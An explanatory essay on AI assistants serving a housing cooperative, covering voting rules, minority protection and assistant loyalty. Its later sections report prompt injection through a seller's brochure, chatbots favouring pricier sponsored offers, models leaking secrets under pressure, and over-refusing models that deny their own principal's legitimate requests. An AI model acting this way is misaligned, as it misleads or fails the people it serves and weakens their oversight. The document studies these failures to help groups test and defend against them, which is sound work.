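A cooperative could also use AI representatives to rehearse a meeting, by giving nine agents the members' opening views and seeing whether they settle on a plan. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) gives a reason to distrust the result.

The study uses records of 100 human groups that discussed a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. In the usual version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and players must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is A and 7, and most people get it wrong. Shao gave each human participant an AI counterpart that started from that person's answer from before the discussion, then had the AI groups discuss the puzzle. The agents used the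 same DeepSeek model, in a chat mode and in a slower reasoning mode.

About a fifth of the human participants never posted a message, and a silent member with an old answer breaks a group's unanimity, so a fairer comparison uses only the human groups in which everyone posted. Of these 45 groups, 51.1% ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% for the chat agents and 95.6% for the reasoning agents. Shao adopted this comparison after seeing the data, but another way of handling silent members gave almost the same gaps.

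Agreement among the agents was also a poor sign that they were right. To test whether the agents were just remembering a famous puzzle, Shao replaced its letters and numbers with neutral words such as "maple" and "lantern". The figures below are shares of all groups.

| Groups | Agreed on the right answer | Agreed on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human, original puzzle | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Chat agents, original puzzle | 54.0% | 32.0% |
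| Reasoning agents, original puzzle | 84.0% | 12.0% |
| Chat agents, reworded puzzle | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Reasoning agents, reworded puzzle | 24.7% | 74.0% |

Both figures in the human row are lower because they include silent members. The bottom row shows that the reasoning agents agreed almost every time on the reworded puzzle, but three-quarters of the groups agreed on a wrong answer.

When Shao stopped the agents from seeing each other's messages, full agreement among chat agents fell from 87% to 31%, which suggests they had mostly been following each other. Among reasoning agents it fell only from 100% to 91%. The reasoning agents reached the same answer without discussion, despite their different starting points, probably because each was the same model working on the same puzzle, so nine such representatives provide much closer to one independent opinion than nine.

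It is unclear how far this applies to the cooperative's choice, because the puzzle has a correct answer, while members who disagree about a lift may simply want different things. On a subjective task, Shao found the opposite error, with agents agreeing less than people did. Habermolt's look-alike opinions and the discussions that ended at the first opportunity suggest that agents can also agree too much on policy questions, but neither study compared its agents with human groups discussing the same question. A rehearsal could still help find arguments that members haven't considered, but the agents' agreement or disagreement on a plan is very weak evidence of whether the members will agree.

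## Protecting minority interests

Only maximin, which ranks plans by their lowest score, gives the cooperative's two fund supporters their first choice. Whether they have grounds to complain about the other rules depends on what a minority can claim from a group. It may claim to be heard, meaning its views reach the people who decide and appear accurately in the drafts they work from. It may claim a proportional share of outcomes, so that two-ninths of the members get their way on about two-ninths of the group's decisions. Or it may claim to be spared serious harm, whatever else the group does.

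A system can meet one of these claims and fail the others. Suppose the assistant writes a page on why the two households fear for their savings, and everyone reads it, but the group still spends its whole budget on solar panels. The two households were heard but received no share of the money. Suppose instead that the assistant sets aside 20,000 euros for the fund without asking anyone's reasons. Both households then get their share, but the rest of the money goes to a project that raises the monthly charge beyond what one of the two can pay, and she has to move out. A statute that forbids steep rises in the charge would have protected her, even if nobody had listened to her and her side had lost every vote.

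A good result on one claim is therefore weak evidence about the others. The Habermas Machine's revised statements gave minority opinions slightly more weight than the minority's share of the group. This is an encouraging sign that minorities can be heard, but it doesn't show what share of a budget a minority would get.

### Being heard in a summary

Unlike a nine-member cooperative, a city with thousands of comments needs a summary, and officials who rely on it will never see a view it leaves out. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 Americans' opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, then had language models summarise each set. A smaller model, trained on human ratings, scored how well a summary captured each person's opinion, from 0 to 1.

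The researchers identified minorities in two ways. First, they asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States, and counted those who said yes. Second, they used software to convert the texts to numbers and pick out those unusually far from their neighbours. On tariffs, they did this separately for supporters, opponents and neutral participants, taking the most unusual tenth of each group. On AI, they did it within eight topics.

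| How the researchers identified the minority | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI | Models with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' own reports | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 | all |
| Unusual texts | 0.03 on average | 0.04 on average | most |

These gaps are small, but larger than chance would produce. When the researchers split the opinions at random into groups of the same sizes, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002. In a broader test of 18 models, the best and worst overall scores differed by 0.07.

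The two methods overlapped by less than 10% in the people they picked out. Participants who thought of themselves as a minority often wrote hesitantly, for example saying that they would need more data to judge the tariffs. The software found people with rare arguments, such as one who thought tariffs would restart conversations about race. These people usually didn't realise that their views were unusual.

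Neither method isolates the people who took the less popular side. Because the software searched within each side of the tariff question, it could select a supporter with an odd reason and pass over an ordinary opponent. Hesitant opinions may also score badly because they give a summary little to capture, and the judging model's scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with human ratings. The size of the gap is therefore quite uncertain. Its direction seems more secure, since two very different sets of people both scored lower.

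One possible remedy is to count opinions before writing about them. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) tests this on film reviews, where critics openly disagreed about at least one aspect of roughly 40% of the films. The system extracts each critic's verdict on matters such as plot and pacing, then combines the verdicts by a fixed formula. A language model writes the summary from the combined result alone. Results varied less across models with this method. Some strong models did about as well when they read the reviews and settled the disagreements themselves, but others did much worse.

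A formula can still favour the majority. If it selects the verdict with the least total disagreement with the critics, the larger side will usually prevail on each point. A group could avoid this by having the assistant print the counts beside any text it writes, for example "seven members accept the lift and two don't".

### Losing every time

People who lose every vote get little comfort from being heard. Suppose five members of the cooperative always want one thing and the other four always want another. Under majority rule the five win every vote, so the four, a persistent minority, get nothing no matter how many decisions the cooperative makes.

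Wins are spread more evenly when majorities shift. If each member took either side at random on every question, a given member would win whenever at least four of the other eight agreed with her, which happens about 64% of the time. Over a hundred votes, each member would win about 64. In the divided cooperative, five members win all hundred and the other four win none. Average satisfaction barely reflects this difference, since 56% of members like each result in the divided cooperative, compared with an average of 64% in the shifting one.

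Adding up scores helps the minority of four only when they care more than 1.25 times as much as the majority of five. If both sides care equally, the minority loses again, and members who expect to lose every vote have little reason to accept the next result. An assistant that treats each decision separately can't detect this pattern, so it needs a record of who got what in earlier decisions.

With such a record, the group could take turns, and the bloc of four would make four of every nine decisions. The decisions would have to be of similar importance, because choosing the colour of the stairwell doesn't make up for losing out on the lift.

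*Consensus vs. Dissent* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2026) found that taking turns did fairly well, and also tested whether a language model can choose a suitable rule for each group. The researchers trained a small model on people's ratings of earlier group recommendations. For a new group, their system works out what six fixed rules would recommend, has the model predict how people would rate each recommendation, and uses the rule with the best predicted ratings. The researchers then asked 284 people to judge restaurant recommendations for invented groups of five. Each participant saw only one method's results and rated them from −3 to 3.

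| Method | Fair to all | Members will be satisfied | Members will agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule chosen by the model | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Taking turns | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Sum of ratings | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Maximin | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Approval voting | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Majority | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Highest single rating | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

Four of the invented groups had four similar members and one dissenter. For these groups, participants expected the model's choice to produce more satisfaction than the majority rule or the highest single rating, and more agreement than the majority rule. The study reports no such advantage over taking turns or adding up the ratings, which is unsurprising because the model chose each of those methods for two of the four groups. Across all groups, the seven methods' fairness ratings showed no statistically significant differences.

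The participants were also outsiders, so the dissenter never got to say how it felt to be outvoted. A cooperative could probably get most of the benefit by adopting turn-taking or the sum as its rule in advance, instead of letting a model choose the rule after seeing everyone's ratings.

### A share in proportion to numbers

Proportional representation extends the idea of taking turns to choices that a group makes all at once. If n members choose k items, any bloc of at least n/k like-minded members deserves one of them. With nine members and three items, a bloc needs three members. The four panel supporters and the three lift supporters therefore qualify as blocs, while the two fund supporters are one member short.

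The two bond fund supporters do better if the cooperative divides its money equally. Each household then controls 10,000 euros, and the two can put their 20,000 into the fund, which accepts any amount. Equal budgets suit options like this that can be funded at any level, but the lift needs most of the 90,000 euros and its three supporters control only 30,000. Unless other households contributed, the lift would not be built, even though it beats both rival plans in a straight vote.

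Written statements are easier to divide than lifts. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, set out to summarise many people's opinions in a short slate of statements with a proportional guarantee. Their process has four steps:

1. Participants answer open questions and rate a few example statements.
2. The system looks for n/k people who could agree on a statement and writes one that makes the least satisfied of them as satisfied as possible.
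3. A language model predicts how each participant would rate the statement, and the system assigns it to the n/k people with the highest predictions.
4. Those people leave the pool, and the system repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has k statements.

The guarantee is called balanced justified representation. The slate violates this guarantee if at least n/k people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, while each of them rates their assigned statement below that level. The other statement can be any that someone could write, not only one on a list.

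We can apply the process to the cooperative by treating the three plans as statements and the scores as ratings. The panels go on the slate first, which removes three of their four supporters from the pool. The lift goes on next, which removes its three supporters. The two fund supporters and one panel supporter remain. Their lowest score is 0 for the panels, 3 for the lift and 4 for the fund, so the fund takes the last place. The two fund supporters get a statement because the remaining panel supporter gave the fund a 4. If she had given it a 2, the slate would have contained the lift twice.

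Fish and colleagues prove their guarantee assuming that the system always finds the best statement and predicts every rating correctly. When they tested GPT-4o, its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6, and it put 87% of pairs with different ratings in the right order. An error of 0.93 corresponds to about one and a half points on the cooperative's ten-point scale, more than the single point that put the fund on the slate. A minority close to the threshold therefore depends heavily on the model's accuracy.

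GPT-4o was good at writing a statement for a given set of people but struggled to work out which people could agree, so the researchers used ordinary clustering software for that step. Even with better prompting, no process can guarantee this kind of representation in every case with 100 people and five statements if the model reads at most 16 people's views at a time. But if opinions have enough structure, a random sample works with high probability, and its size doesn't have to grow with the population.

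In a trial on abortion policy, the system turned 100 US residents' opinions into five statements. The researchers then matched 100 new people to the statements in equal groups. Of these, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well", which is impressive on such a divisive subject. However, a view needed 20 holders to be guaranteed a place, so one held by only ten people could be left out. The trial also concerns whether people are heard more than whether they share in outcomes, since a legislature could read all five statements and enact only one.

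### Letting a harmed group block an option

A proportional share can't compensate for every harm. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, study rules that let people block an option outright. Each member scores every option and says which ones she finds acceptable. The rule returns the options that survive, and the group chooses among them later. In the basic version, a coalition of s members out of n blocks an option if

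- none of them finds it acceptable, and
- the share of all options that every one of them prefers to it is greater than 1 − s/n.

Roughly speaking, a third of the members can rule out the third of the options that they like least.

Suppose the cooperative's members accept any plan they scored 5 or higher. Five of the nine members gave the panels a zero and prefer both other plans. That is two-thirds of the plans, which is more than 1 − 5/9, so these members block the panels. The four panel supporters block the fund in the same way, because two-thirds is also more than 1 − 4/9. Only the two fund supporters find the lift unacceptable. They prefer just one of the three plans to it, and one-third is less than 1 − 2/9, so they cannot block the lift.

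Under this version, two members could block a plan they both rank last on a list of five, but they can't block any plan on a list of three. Whoever writes the list can therefore weaken the protection by keeping the list short, or by adding plans that the minority likes even less. The rule also uses rankings and acceptability to measure harm, so it can't distinguish a plan that would annoy someone from one that would make her lose her home.

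The basic version has the opposite fault too, since it lets through options that hardly anyone wants. Across nine surveys about political elections, the least popular surviving candidate typically had the approval of about 4% of voters. Dong and colleagues therefore prefer a version in which a coalition's power depends on how many people approve of the option it is challenging. The coalition blocks the option if

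s / (number who approve) > 1 − (share of options that all s members prefer)

Under this rule, the two fund supporters can block the panels by themselves, because only four members approve of the panels and 2/4 is more than 1/3. If the other seven members all approved, the two could not block them, because 2/7 is less than 1/3. Every option that survives has the approval of at least half the members. Doubling everyone's blocking power would also ensure this, but two members out of nine could then always rule out up to 44% of the options. The approval-weighted version guarantees them 29%, compared with 22% in the basic version.

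The researchers also found that majorities override cohesive minorities quite often in realistic data. Plain majority approval let through an option that a minority could block under the basic rule in 50 of 319 cases in which people judged AI answers to ethical questions, and in 37 of 60 cases about who should receive a donated kidney. The approval-weighted version never let such an option through, as the theorem guarantees.

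*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar veto to the choice of one shared statement. A language model writes a set of drafts, a randomly chosen member deletes the one she likes least, and this continues until one draft remains. A version for the cooperative would start with ten drafts and let each of the nine members delete one.

They argue that the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, can fail minorities. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral drafts that everyone regards as interchangeable and one that insults a minority, and a bare majority slightly prefers the insult. The insulting draft wins, because the Schulze method gives an option no advantage for having many near-copies. This is useful against duplicate listings, but here it removes the evidence that the insult is a fringe option. With the proportional veto, any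 group larger than 1% of the members could block the insulting draft.

In tests with simulated voters, Chooi and colleagues measured how much they would have to weaken the veto before no coalition could block the chosen statement, so lower scores are better. On abortion, a procedure closely related to theirs scored 0.001, the Schulze method 0.011 and plurality 0.087. GPT models that wrote their own common-ground statements scored between 0.003 and 0.010. But when all the voters were conservatives, a model given 20 of their statements scored 0.23, which was worse than picking a statement at random (0.18). Adding descriptions of the voters reduced the score to 0.11. The model's version of common ground seems to fit the general public, so a group with unusual members may get a compromise better suited to other people. Since a language model also simulated the voters, results for real groups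 might differ.

Vetoes can also stop a group from acting. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), language models bargained for three groups, each trying to get the most for its own group. When the groups' interests conflicted, majority rule passed 15 of 24 proposals, each at some group's expense. Unanimity passed only two, and both benefited all three groups.

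A lack of good plans didn't cause the deadlock. In a later set of 60 games under unanimity, two of the four available plans benefited all three groups, and the representative with the most to lose always asked for one of them. But another representative made the only offer, and usually proposed a plan that benefited its own group most. Only six games ended in a deal that helped everyone. When the proposer could see how many groups each plan would benefit, the number rose to 31, which is still only about as many as a proposer choosing at random would offer.

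From the votes alone, the vetoing group would have looked like the obstacle. Ali used one model for all three roles in each experiment, with known payoffs, so the numbers may not hold for people. It is still plausible that a cooperative that gives members a veto should also let them put their own compromise to a vote, and that its assistant should show how many members each plan would leave better off.

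### Extreme and insincere members

Rules that protect a minority give its members power, and some of them may have unreasonable wishes or lie. Maximin, which picks the option with the highest minimum score, is especially vulnerable to this. Suppose eight members score the lift 8 and a rooftop sauna 2, while the ninth scores the lift 1 and the sauna 3. The sauna's lowest score is 2 and the lift's is 1, so under maximin the group builds the sauna. The result is the same whether the ninth member is desperate, is merely stubborn or has invented her scores.

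Proportional rules limit the damage one member can do. With equal budgets, the sauna enthusiast controls 10,000 euros however strongly she feels. If nine members each delete one of ten drafts, she can remove only one. The basic blocking rule considers how she ranks the options and which ones she accepts, not how low her scores are, so strong feelings give her no extra power.

A coordinated group can still gain by lying. Suppose the four panel supporters could live with the fund, which they scored 4. If all four falsely call it unacceptable, they block it, though three would not be enough. The other five have already blocked the panels, so only the lift remains, which the four slightly prefer to the fund. Dong and colleagues assume that members answer honestly and leave incentives to later work.

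Vetoes also favour people who are content with no change. If the cooperative's members veto every plan, the money stays in the bank, which probably bothers the cautious fund supporters less than it bothers the member who can't manage the stairs.

These are good reasons to reject maximin and unlimited vetoes, but they don't justify leaving everything to the majority. A bloc of five can also be extreme or insincere, and majority rule doesn't limit what it takes. The strength of the objection also varies across the three claims. Hearing everyone does little harm, even when a member is exaggerating. A proportional share depends on headcount, which is hard to fake in a building with nine households.

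Protection from serious harm is the easiest to abuse, because a member can block a plan just by claiming that it would hurt her. Tying this protection to checkable facts seems safer than tying it to scores. The cooperative could agree in advance that no plan may cut off access to a flat or raise the monthly charge above a fixed share of any household's income. A member could then stop a harmful plan on her own, but not one she merely disliked. She would have to disclose her income or a health problem such as failing knees, though perhaps only to the assistant.

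## Loyalty to the whole group

A rule that protects the two fund supporters helps them only if the assistant applies it faithfully. Suppose the cooperative's chair set the assistant up, wrote its standing instructions and pays the subscription, and her cousin sells solar panels. If the assistant recommends the panels, the other eight households may wonder whom it is working for. They can't tell from the recommendation alone, because the panels win under plurality even without the chair's influence.

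An assistant is loyal to a group if its advice depends on the members' preferences, the relevant facts and the group's current goals and rules, and on nothing else. Let R be the advice, P the preferences, F the facts and G the current goals and rules, including any agreed weights. Let z stand for everything else, such as who pays for the assistant or who sells the panels. Loyalty requires

R(P, F, G, z) = R(P, F, G, z′)

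for any two values of z. Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so the two sides should match in how often the assistant recommends each plan.

On this definition, an assistant can misjudge electricity prices and still be loyal, but not if its misjudgements depend on who is selling the panels. Loyalty isn't enough for good advice, because an assistant that recommended solar panels to every group would also satisfy the equation.

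### Four breaches

The assistant's maker, or a seller who pays the maker, may gain from the assistant's advice. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, call this the agentic loyalty problem. In their example, a user wants an item for less than 500 dollars. The software finds it at 425 and at 450 dollars and picks the more expensive offer because the company that runs the software has a deal with that seller. The user got what she asked for, so the software would pass a test of obedience, and she may never learn of the cheaper offer. The cooperative would be in the same position if the cousin's firm paid the platform for referrals. Software can also be biased without any payment. Riedl and Desai imagine software that chooses a more expensive seller because that seller campaigns against animal cruelty, a cause that the software's training favours. Similarly, training that favoured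 renewable energy could tilt the cooperative's assistant towards the panels.

One member may also gain at the others' expense, whether she pays for the assistant, administers it or is just the most insistent. The administrator has an advantage from the start. Under the February 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models, as Riedl and Desai describe them, a model should obey the platform first, then the developer and then the user. If the chair writes the set-up and her neighbours only send messages, an innocent line such as "give priority to projects that cut energy bills" can take priority over requests from all eight of them. She could also tell the assistant to count first choices, the only one of the six rules under which the panels win. Yang and colleagues warn that models with no explicit rule for settling conflicts may favour assertive wording. In the budget discussions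 that Anthis and colleagues ran, stubborn agents got more for their users.

An outsider can steer the assistant through the text it reads. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) explains that language models don't reliably separate instructions they should follow from text they are only meant to read. If the cousin's online brochure contains a line telling AI systems to rank his firm first, the assistant may obey it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

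The assistant may also pursue a goal the group has dropped, even if no one has a rival interest. Suppose the members resolved last year to cut energy bills, then voted this spring to put access first. Nobody updated the assistant's set-up, so it still ranks plans by the energy they save. Goals can also change less formally, for example when members' predictions shift. Habermolt's agents had a similar fault. When users corrected them, the agents' earlier opinions in similar deliberations stayed the same. Long memory makes the problem worse because the old resolution remains on file beside the new one.

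Each of these breaches can lead the AI to recommend buying solar panels, but each needs a different remedy. The cooperative can ask the AI's maker about its commercial deals, let every member read the AI's set-up, keep suppliers' documents separate from instructions and attach a date to each goal.

### The duty of loyalty and the duty of impartiality

Human agents cause the same problems, and the law's main answer is the fiduciary duty of loyalty. A fiduciary is someone who holds power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. Kolt lists four things that this duty forbids an agent to do under American law:

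- take a personal benefit from transactions made for the principal;
- support the other side in such a transaction;
- compete with the principal or help the principal's competitors;
- use the principal's property or confidential information for the agent's own purposes or a third party's.

A human managing agent would break the first rule by taking a commission from the cousin, and the fourth by telling him the cooperative's budget to give him an advantage. Under this duty, the principal does not have to foresee every trick, because the agent must interpret unclear instructions according to the principal's interests. Agents must also tell the principal facts that matter to it, including their own breaches.

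These rules deal mostly with people outside the relationship. American agency law recognises coprincipals, meaning several people who appoint one agent for the same matter, but a ban on secret commissions doesn't help when coprincipals want different things. Trust law addresses this kind of conflict by requiring a trustee with several beneficiaries to be impartial, giving due regard to each beneficiary's interest under the trust. The standard example is a trust that pays its income to a widow for life and then passes the capital to her children. The trustee would favour the widow by buying only high-yielding assets that lose their value, or the children by buying only land that pays nothing for thirty years.

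The cooperative has a similar split if some households plan to move within three years and others expect to stay for twenty. An impartial assistant wouldn't ignore either side or pick a voting rule because it suits the chair. But impartiality alone wouldn't settle the choice between the lift and the fund, since an honest trustee could defend several of the six rules. Due regard doesn't have to mean equal treatment, so the group still has to decide how much weight to give each side's interests.

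When an agent has several principals, its duty to tell them relevant facts can also conflict with its duty to keep one member's confidence. If a member privately tells the assistant about her failing knees, her neighbours might want to know before they vote on the lift. Even a hint that access matters more than the scores suggest may reveal what she said. The group should probably decide what the assistant may keep private, and tell members this before they confide in it.

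The parts of the law that describe good conduct fit software fairly well. A ban on hidden commissions makes as much sense for an AI system as for a person. So does the rule that an agent may hand work to a subagent only if the principal seems to consent or there is an emergency. That rule would cover an assistant that hands the task of comparing suppliers to another company's chatbot.

The parts of agency law that produce good conduct fit AI systems badly. Human agents agree to serve, and they can lose money or go to prison if they cheat. Riedl and Desai point out that software faces no such penalties. Giving it financial motives might make things worse. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who argues that a program that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest with everyone it worked for. The duty to disclose is also hard to apply because it covers what an agent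 knows, and researchers can't yet reliably establish that for a model.

It therefore seems best to judge the assistant by the fiduciary standard but penalize the company that runs it and the chair who configures it. The chair should declare her cousin's business whether or not software is involved.

Kolt also considers a presumption of disloyalty, under which an AI agent would have to explain how its actions serve the user. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agent, but an explanation is weak evidence. One known failure of these systems, according to Syed and colleagues, is that their stated reasons may not reflect how they reached an answer. The cooperative's assistant could write a persuasive case for solar panels regardless of what had biased it towards them, so its behaviour is better evidence than its explanation.

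### Sponsors and sales pages

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies what chatbots do when the company's advertising income conflicts with the user's interests. In one test, a model could recommend either of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. According to a summary by the marketing site Goodie, 18 of 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time, although their instructions only gently suggested favouring the sponsor. The rates ranged from 28% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

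A model can also do better on one measure than on another. GPT-5.1 recommended the sponsored flight about half the time but disrupted purchases by bringing up sponsored options 94% of the time, according to FeedBagel's *Study Finds Most AI Chatbots Prioritize Ad Revenue Over User Welfare* (2026). Newer models may behave differently, but the result still matters for a cooperative whose chair writes the set-up, because a mild preference for one seller was enough to change the advice.

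Users can counter an assistant's bias towards sponsored products by asking for a comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats four experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. A user request of about thirty tokens (roughly twenty words) removed the sponsorship effect in every model. The table presumably works because it shows the user the cheaper option and lets her choose for herself. The cooperative could ask for the price, output and warranty of every supplier's panels in one table. Members would still have to check that the assistant hadn't left a supplier out. A comparison also doesn't help when the sponsored products are harmful in themselves and the user shouldn't buy any of them.

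Sellers can influence an assistant without paying its maker. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tests six models from three providers on web pages containing nudges, which are design features that steer people's choices. Some nudges, such as preselected options, work on people automatically, while others prompt them to reflect. The models were highly susceptible, and extra reasoning changed which kind of nudge affected them most but didn't make them immune. An assistant could therefore favour the cousin's panels because his sales page is well designed, even with a slower reasoning mode switched on.

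Prompt injection is cruder and better documented. Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which an agent built on GPT-4 obeyed the planted instruction about a quarter of the time. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the figure is a poor guide to today's models. The cooperative can reduce the risk by having a separate session copy only prices and specifications from each brochure, so the assistant comparing the plans never reads the sales text.

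### Muses-Bench and obedience to given priorities

Tests of sponsorship involve one customer and a company. Muses-Bench, which Yang and colleagues published in April 2026 and later revised, examines conflicts among the principals themselves. Their results on conflicting requests and meetings come from this benchmark, which tests 26 models in three workplace scenarios.

In the first, people of different rank send requests, some of which conflict, and the model must decide which to accept and then carry them out. The researchers score the choice of requests by

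F₁ = 2 × (valid requests accepted) / (requests accepted + valid requests)

If four requests are valid and the model accepts three of them and one invalid request, it scores 6/8, or 0.75. It loses points for accepting a request it should refuse and for refusing one it should accept.

In the second scenario, the model controls access to confidential information, such as a salary database. Some users have permission to see it, and others try to persuade the model to give them access, for example by inventing an authorisation. One score measures whether the model withholds the information from users without permission, and another measures whether it helps users who have permission. The third scenario is the meeting task, in which the model also fails if it assumes someone is available without confirmation.

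| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Privacy | Help for authorised users | Meetings arranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

Conflict between users lowers scores even for these models, which are among the strongest in the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, fell from 94.2% to 86.8%. Confidentiality also declines as a conversation goes on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score drops from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, so a member who checked once whether the assistant could keep a secret might trust it too much.

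GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever reveals anything, but it often fails to help people who are entitled to an answer. In a cooperative, this might mean refusing to show members their own accounts. GLM-5.3 comes much closer to both protecting information and helping people entitled to it, and it has the best record at arranging meetings, but it still fails one time in five.

Keeping track of separate people seems to cause much of the difficulty with meetings. The researchers reran the task on four models with the same constraints, but with one organiser who answered for everyone from the participants' calendars. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. If the cooperative let the chair speak for all nine households, the assistant would probably make fewer mistakes, but it would hear about every neighbour's wishes only through the chair, who has a cousin in the solar trade.

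Other people's presence also affects how well a model protects confidential information, but the effect differs between models. GPT-5.2 leaked restricted information in 32% of episodes when an intruder was the only person talking to it, and in none when legitimate users were also present. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score, however, fell about three times as far when others were present as when the intruder was alone. Testing an assistant with one member at a time may therefore be a poor way to predict how it behaves with the whole group.

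Muses-Bench measures how well a model obeys priorities that somebody has already set. In the first scenario rank settles conflicts, in the second a list of permissions does, and in the third every required person has to be free for the meeting. A model could score 100 and still have no fair way to choose between a lift and a bond fund. It could also serve the chair perfectly if told that she outranks everyone. The researchers treat the hierarchy as a setting in the test rather than a recommendation, and warn that using seniority alone could worsen existing inequalities of power. High scores would still be useful to the cooperative, because an assistant has to be able to follow stated rules before it can apply fair ones. The users and workplaces were synthetic, and the absolute success rates for meetings changed considerably when a different model played the users.

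### PrincipalBench and the cost of keeping secrets

Once the cooperative has chosen a plan, its assistant may have to negotiate with a supplier. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, June 2026) tests loyalty in this setting with PrincipalBench, a set of 75 tasks. An AI agent acts for one principal and talks in a separate channel to a counterparty, who probes and pressures it. The researchers sort the tasks into six types of failure. In the examples below, the cooperative's assistant is negotiating with a lift installer and the members will pay up to 70,000 euros.

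| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | The agent reveals a private fact | It tells the installer that the limit is 70,000 euros |
| Capitulation | The agent gives way under pressure | The installer demands 72,000 euros today, and it agrees |
| Posture | The agent weakens the principal's position without stating a fact | It says the members are desperate to start |
| Authoring | The agent puts the secret in a document | Its request for quotes mentions the limit |
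| Moderation | The agent breaks a third party's confidence | It names a subtenant who can't manage the stairs |
| Sanity | The agent refuses a reasonable request from its own principal | It won't summarise the members' own notes for them |

The last type is there because an agent that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Li and Shi compared 13 models on 36 core tasks, under three sets of instructions with five repeats. A second language model judged whether the agent had harmed its principal by giving something away or refusing to help. Nine models caused harm in at most 20% of cases. The researchers call these models selective because they mostly turn down the counterparty's probing but still do what the principal asks. Three over-refusing models caused harm far more often: GPT-5-mini in 53.6% of cases, GPT-5 in 71.1% and Qwen3.5-27B in 75.3%. GLM-4.6 was in between,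 at 46%.

On 24 new tasks, the over-refusing models leaked in 1% of cases but missed a legitimate instruction in 82%. The selective models leaked in 18% and missed a legitimate instruction in 9%. A group that tested only for leaks would therefore choose the over-refusing models.

Instructions helped some models. The researchers wrote seven rules, including treating the counterparty as an unverified stranger and keeping private limits out of public offers. Harm in Qwen3-32B's cases fell from 25% to 12%, though this comparison rests on one run. The over-refusing models did not improve and may have become worse. The rules also led an agent to treat its own principal as the stranger and refuse her reasonable requests in 9 of 12 probes. Tagging each message as coming from the principal or a third party reduced this to 3 of 12. A cooperative would need more detailed tags, because each member is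 both a principal and someone from whom the assistant may have to keep another member's secrets.

Li and Shi argue that leaking and over-refusing trade off against each other for structural reasons. When they retrained small models in several ways, each improvement on one problem made the other worse. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that practice against hostile agents in the previous model's training had contributed to dishonesty. Removing that practice made Opus 4.8 more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

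The trade-off looks real for the systems tested, but the evidence is too limited to call it structural. Most of the retraining used models with about eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for helping authorised users on Muses-Bench. These results suggest that a better model can do well on both, although the two benchmarks set different tasks.

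The results also call for caution because Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents of this kind, and because a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the researchers' direction. The main judge, GPT-5-mini, was also one of the models tested. However, three judges agreed completely on 60 clear-cut cases, so the large gap between the two sets of models is probably real. A language model played every counterparty, and a human salesman might find weaknesses that it missed. PrincipalBench also gives the agent one principal with one set of interests, so it doesn't test whether an agent that resists a lift installer would also resist the chair of the group it serves.

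### Tests that a group can run

The definition of loyalty suggests a test. Members can check whether the AI's advice adapts when they change something that ought to matter, such as the group's goal, and stays the same when they change something that ought not to.

The simplest test for favouritism is to swap names. Suppose the assistant adds up the scores but secretly counts the chair's at one and a half times their value. The chair supports the panels, so the totals become 45 for the panels, 58.5 for the lift and 56 for the fund. The lift wins, as it would have done anyway, and nobody notices. Now the members exchange her name with that of a fund supporter and leave the nine rows of scores as they were. The totals become 40, 57.5 and 59, and the fund wins. The swap exposes favouritism that had no effect on the real decision. Since the result depends on which row gets the chair's name, members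 should try the swap with every kind of row.

One run of each version isn't enough. Suppose the assistant recommends the panels in 14 of 20 runs with the real names and in 8 of 20 with the names exchanged. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. The same percentages over 100 runs of each version would leave little doubt that the names affect the recommendation.

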